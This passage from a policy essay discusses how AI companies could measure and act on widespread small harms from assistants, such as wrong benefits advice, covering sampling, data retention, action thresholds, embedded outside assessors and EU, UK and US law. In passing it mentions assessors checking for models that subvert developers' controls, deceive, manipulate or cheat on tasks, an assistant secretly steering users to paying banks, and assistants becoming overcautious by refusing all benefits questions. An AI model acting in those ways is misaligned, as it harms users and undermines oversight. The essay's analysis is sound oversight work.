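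Suppose that in June an adviser discovers that the assistant has been telling some carers they can't claim a benefit they're entitled to. If 2% of conversations are about household money, the sample contains about 36,000 of them from the six months since the last big update. Reviewers confirm the mistake in 36 of these, but find only two cases in the six months before the update. The update probably caused the mistake, so the company knows where to look for the fault.

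Each conversation in the sample represents 10,000, so 36 cases suggest about 360,000 bad conversations. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 250,000 to 500,000. Fewer people had these conversations, since some will have asked more than once, and fewer still lost money. A survey of affected users could show how many gave up a claim.

#### Deciding whom to tell

The company now knows roughly how many carers it misled, but its sample contains only 36 of those conversations. To find the others, it can run the classifier over all the chats it still has. Many of the flags will be wrong, but that matters less here than when estimating prevalence. An unnecessary message with a link to the official benefits checker takes a user a minute to deal with, whereas a carer who never gets the message could miss out on thousands of pounds.

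To reach users whose chats no longer exist, the company could show an in-app notice to everyone who used that model during those six months. The FCA dropped its plan to make lenders write to all customers, partly to save money, but an in-app notice costs very little. The notice should not reveal to someone sharing the phone that the owner had asked about benefits.

A £20 loss on savings calls for a lighter response. The company could publish the error and have the assistant mention it the next time an affected user asks about money. People who received hundreds of warnings a year about small mistakes would learn to ignore the one about their benefits.

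#### Testing a retired model

A company that has deleted the conversations but kept the old model can still test that model with scripted questions. The answers would show whether the benefits mistake existed before the update and how often the old model made it under test conditions, but not what real users had asked. For questions that relied on web search, the company would also need copies of the pages as they were at the time. Otherwise, the old model would base its advice on today's interest rates.

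### How long to keep conversations

The main companies' retention rules were not designed for reviewing past conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for five years if users let it train models on them, and would still keep other users' chats for 30 days. OpenAI's policy that year was to keep ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deleted them, then normally remove them within 30 days. Google's default setting deleted Gemini activity after 18 months, but Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

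Under rules like these, a company may have many old conversations but not a representative sample, because users' choices largely determine which ones are kept. A harm could be concentrated among the users whose records disappear first.

Still, there are good reasons to delete old conversations. People tell assistants things they have told nobody else, and removing a name doesn't make a chat anonymous if it describes an unusual illness in a small town. European and British data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data and gives people a right to have it deleted in many circumstances, with some exceptions for research and statistics. Stored chats can also end up with people their authors didn't expect to see them. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case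 brought by newspapers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but had to keep storing new chats until September.

Keeping every conversation for years would be hard to justify when a small sample is enough to answer most questions about how common a harm was. Keeping one conversation in 10,000 for about five years seems a reasonable compromise. The company should remove names and account details, encrypt the sample and store it apart from the data it uses for training and advertising. Reviewers should have to put their question in writing before they open the sample, and an outside body should be able to see who has opened it. The drawback is that the company can't trace the people in the sample, so it would have to rely on general notices once its ordinary records had expired. Researchers would still need volunteers to study slow harms such as dependence.

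Users should be able to opt out, and deleting a chat should also delete the copy in the sample. The company can link the two without keeping account details in the sample by storing a random code with each copy and the matching code in the user's chat history. It can also count deletions by month and broad topic. If a third of the sampled conversations about debt have been deleted, a reviewer needs to know that before concluding that the assistant's debt advice was sound.

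## Who must act on a finding, and when

A company can measure a harm accurately and still do nothing about it. The British regulator had its own evidence of payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-selling in November 2005, but lenders kept selling the worst kind of policy until 2009. An action threshold can shorten this kind of delay.

### What an action threshold needs

The table uses the example of an assistant that wrongly tells people they can't claim a state benefit.

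| Part | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Wrong answers in 5,000 random conversations about benefits each month | The company switches to a more flattering definition |
| Level | Ten confirmed cases | Managers argue about how bad is bad enough |
| Deadline | A decision within 14 days | The investigation never ends |
| Named decision-maker | The head of safety, who can overrule the product team | Everyone waits for someone else |
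| Record | A dated note of the estimate, the decision and the reasons, even if the decision is to do nothing | Nobody can later find out who knew what |

The measure has to specify the sample size. If the company read only 500 conversations, it would almost never find ten cases, even if the assistant gave a wrong answer in three of every thousand.

The threshold also needs a default action in case the deadline passes without a decision, because otherwise anyone who wants to leave the product unchanged benefits from delay. The company could restore the previous version of the assistant or, if that version has the same fault, send everyone who asks about benefits to the official checker.

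AI companies can act quickly when a fault is obvious. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured, so the company paused its use and added new tests and monitoring before restoring some access. OpenAI concluded that it needs "the ability to pause or roll back when needed". People noticed those failures, but they may not notice poor savings advice, so a company has to decide beforehand how much of it should trigger action.

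### Combining prevalence, severity and number of users

Prevalence alone is a poor guide to which harm needs attention first. This table compares two faults in one assistant, using invented figures and assuming that each person asks once.

| | Poor savings advice | Wrong benefits advice |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ask in a month | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share who get the bad answer | 1% | 0.3% |
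| Share of those who act on it | 50% | 40% |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 240 |
| Average loss | £20 | £3,000 |
| Total monthly loss | £200,000 | £720,000 |

The last row comes from multiplying the other figures together:

monthly loss = users who ask × prevalence × share who act × average loss

The savings fault is more than three times as common as the other fault and harms about forty times as many people, but it costs them less than a third as much in total. A company that ranked faults by prevalence would wrongly deal with the savings fault first.

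A monthly level can also let a small harm continue indefinitely. If the company acted only on losses above £480,000 a month, it would never act on the savings advice, though the advice would cost users £2.4 million in a year. A second level of £1 million for the running total would require the company to act in the fifth month.

Some harms, such as replies that ignore a suicidal user, don't belong in this calculation. The company should instead set a threshold for how often such replies occur, because putting a price on each one would give people another thing to argue about without helping them decide.

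### What happens when the level moves

Suppose 0.1% of benefits answers are wrong in a normal month, the lowest rate the company has managed. Reviewers who check 5,000 conversations should then find about five wrong answers. If an update triples the rate to 0.3%, they should find about 15. Both counts will vary by chance.

| Cases needed to trigger action | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of missing the tripled rate in a month |
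|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 7% |
| 13 | 0.2% | 27% |

If the company investigated at seven cases, it would have about three false alarms a year. At 13, it would have one about every forty years, but it would miss a tripled rate in more than a quarter of affected months. It would probably catch the fault a month later, after users had lost another £480,000 above the normal amount.

The right level depends on what the company does when the count reaches it. If a false alarm costs £10,000 in staff time, lowering the level from ten to seven costs about £2,000 in each normal month and saves users about £30,000 in each bad month. The lower level is worthwhile if at least about one month in 15 is bad. Withdrawing the assistant's benefits advice is much more disruptive, so it should require stronger evidence. A company could reasonably start an investigation at seven cases and withdraw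 the advice at 13.

### When the company measures itself

The company pays for every false alarm, but its users bear most of the missed harm. The £30,000 isn't in the company's accounts, so even honest managers would choose a level of 13 or higher if they looked only at those accounts.

Choosing what to measure gives the company even more influence over the result. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' persuasiveness under its main risk framework, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI planned to deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. Ten months later, it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Nothing suggests the two decisions were connected, but a company that sells advertising has good reason to keep measuring how well its assistant can change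 people's minds.

Legal risk can discourage measurement too. Once a company has counted its wrong answers, a claimant's lawyer can ask for the count. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with a company that finds and promptly corrects a fault than with one that never looked.

Companies still have to monitor their own assistants, because they hold the conversations and can correct the assistants fastest. Anthropic's study of conversations that could weaken users' judgement shows that a company will sometimes publish unflattering figures about its own product. But outsiders can't tell which figures a company has decided not to collect.

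### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements covering four organisations.

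| Assessor | Company | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from building advanced models, including loss of human control |
| METR | OpenAI | Unwanted behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
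| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

None of these assessments covers everyday harm to users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which leaves out the public's conversations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers a risk that is also far from everyday harm. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that work against their developers. A model could pass all of these checks and still harm users, for example by directing savers to the wrong bank.

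Transluce comes closest to checking the advice, because it will look at manipulation, and a manipulative model might steer people towards a product. But it will study OpenAI's tests and transcripts from training and evaluation, not ordinary chats. The companies' priorities are defensible, since a model that escaped human control could do far more damage than poor savings advice. Still, the presence of outside assessors is not evidence that anyone independent is checking the advice.

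Some of the pilot's terms would be worth copying for an assessment of everyday harm. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If an assessor asked for a random sample of conversations about money and the company refused, the public would know. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings.

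Other terms are weaker. The pilot lasts only six weeks, OpenAI approves the staff, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz argues that the programme therefore falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though he welcomes it and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors.

Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a report's conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. This should be less of a problem for a study of everyday harm. Knowing what share of users get wrong advice about benefits, for example, would not help a rival train a model.

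Giving assessors access achieves little if nobody has to respond to their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. A company's agreement with an assessor could fix this by including the action threshold, so that the company must act when either its own count or the assessor's reaches it.

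### Other ways to force a decision

Publishing error rates costs the least. If every large company reported each quarter what share of its benefits answers were wrong, journalists and users could compare the companies. The companies would need to use the same definition of a wrong answer, since otherwise the one with the strictest reviewers would look the worst. A regulator or consumer body should therefore write the definition and recheck a few hundred of each company's labels.

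A regulator can obtain figures that a company would never publish voluntarily. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission recently questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For diffuse harm, a regulator could ask a company to apply a particular definition to a random sample from October and hand over the counts, including the labels on which reviewers disagreed. This works only if the regulator knows what to ask for and the company has kept the records.

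Staff may be the only people who know that a company has measured a harm and ignored the result. UK law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and dangers to health or safety. Savings advice that is slightly poor but lawful may not fit any of these categories. The EU has extended its whistleblower protections to breaches of the AI Act, which leaves a similar gap for lawful harms. A company could close the gap by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone who reports a missed action threshold to a regulator.

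Super-complaints suit diffuse harm better than most legal procedures. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, approved consumer bodies, including Which? and Citizens Advice, can complain to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA then has 90 days to publish what it will do and why. Complaints about financial services can go to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) under a similar procedure. The consumer body doesn't have to identify a victim, a broken rule or a minimum loss per person. Which? could combine its scripted tests of money questions with conversations from volunteers and argue that small losses add up.

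The 90 days cover only the first response, and the authority may decide to do nothing. The 2005 PPI super-complaint took more than three years to produce final conclusions. Even so, a super-complaint is probably the best way to make a reluctant regulator look into a harm, and a data request is the best way for that regulator to find out how common it is.

### What the law requires in December 2026

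The table tests each rule against a fault in a general assistant that costs a million people £20 each.

| Rule | Does it cover a general assistant? | Would the loss count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 (monitoring) | Only for a high-risk use | Possibly, as a sign of inaccuracy |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents) | Only for a high-risk use | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (widespread infringements) | Only for a high-risk use | Yes, if the conduct broke EU law in several countries |
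| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable models) | Yes, through the model behind it | Probably not |
| UK Consumer Duty | Only when a regulated financial firm provides it | Yes |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Yes, if the practice was unfair or deceptive |

#### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to collect and review evidence about how those systems perform in use. The purpose, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. This is close to the monitoring needed to detect diffuse harm. But the Act sets no threshold at which a company must act on a small average loss, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

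Most everyday advice falls outside the duty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit among the high-risk uses. A public authority's use of AI to decide whether a carer qualified for a benefit would be high-risk. If an assistant wrongly told the same carer not to apply, the carer could lose the same amount of money, but the assistant would generally not count as high-risk.

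In July 2026, the EU also postponed the Act's high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for the uses listed above now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Articles 72 and 73 will have little practical effect until those dates.

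Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company could argue that a million separate losses of £20 are not serious, even though they total £20 million. The definition doesn't make clear whether the company has to add them up.

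The Act also requires widespread infringements to be reported, as the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* shows. The definition, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers unlawful conduct that has harmed or is likely to harm "the collective interests of individuals". This wording fits diffuse harm well because it sets no minimum loss for each person. If an assistant secretly favoured banks that paid its operator, the practice could break EU consumer law and qualify as a widespread infringement. Advice that was merely poor would not qualify, and the reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems.

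The most capable general-purpose models fall under a separate reporting duty in Article 55, which the draft guidance doesn't cover, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Reporting deadlines for these models run from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Harm to health includes mental health, so a user's psychosis might count, but a slight rise in loneliness among millions of users almost certainly wouldn't.

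#### The UK and the United States

The FCA's Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products on sale. It requires financial firms to monitor retail customers' outcomes, check whether any group does worse, and put right the harm they find. The firm's board must review the results at least once a year. If the duty had applied in 1998, a bank would have had to find out whether its self-employed customers could ever claim on their payment protection insurance (PPI).

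The duty has no minimum loss, so it covers a small loss to each of millions of customers. If a bank's own assistant steered customers to a poor account, the bank would have to look for the problem and correct it. But recommending an ordinary savings account doesn't require FCA authorisation, so the same advice from ChatGPT would usually fall outside the duty. The duty also lets each firm choose its own measures and thresholds, and an annual review is slow for a product that changes every month.

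General consumer law in the UK applies to AI companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for unfair practices such as disguised advertising, but the law doesn't require the company to monitor what happens to its users.

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the commission's 1980 policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people", whereas the AI Act leaves open whether such harms count. The commission still has to discover the harm, though, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to win refunds.

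### The case against heavy monitoring

Reading 5,000 conversations at three minutes each takes 250 hours, so a company that did this every month for eight different harms would need about a dozen full-time reviewers. A company with a billion users can easily afford them. A start-up needs almost as large a sample to get the same precision, but it can't afford the reviewers. A legal duty to monitor should therefore begin at some minimum size, such as a million monthly users.

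Europe's experience strengthens this objection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow national preparations. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of those systems and that the postponement only delayed the problem. A new duty on diffuse harm would face the same problem if it required companies to monitor "all negative effects". Requiring a monthly count of one well-defined error would leave much less to interpret.

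Privacy is a stronger objection. In the benefits example, reviewers would read a conversation from one in every forty people who asked about benefits that month, and many of those conversations would mention illness or debt. Removing names and asking for consent would reduce the intrusion. Reading fewer conversations would also help, but the company would miss more harm.

The Omnibus's new Article 4a, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets companies process sensitive personal data to detect and correct certain biases if artificial or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A company could use this to check whether an assistant gives disabled people worse advice about benefits than it gives others. It could not rely on the article to investigate advice that was equally poor for everyone,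 and the article does not require it to look for bias.

Thresholds could also make assistants too cautious. The easiest way to stop giving wrong benefits advice is to refuse every question about benefits. Suppose 1% of the 200,000 people who ask each month claim £3,000 each that they would otherwise have missed. Refusing to answer would cost those claimants £6 million a month, more than eight times the £720,000 that the wrong answers cost. The company should therefore count unnecessary refusals alongside wrong answers, and the named decision-maker should have to consider both before withdrawing anything.

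Finally, some harms are too vague for a numerical threshold for action. Nobody can defend a rule that a company must change its chatbot when average loneliness rises by 0.05 points, because nobody knows how much loneliness is acceptable or how much of the rise the chatbot caused. For such harms, a warning sign should lead only to an investigation, such as a comparison between two versions of the assistant. The company can still set a deadline for the investigation and name the person who must decide how to respond to the result.
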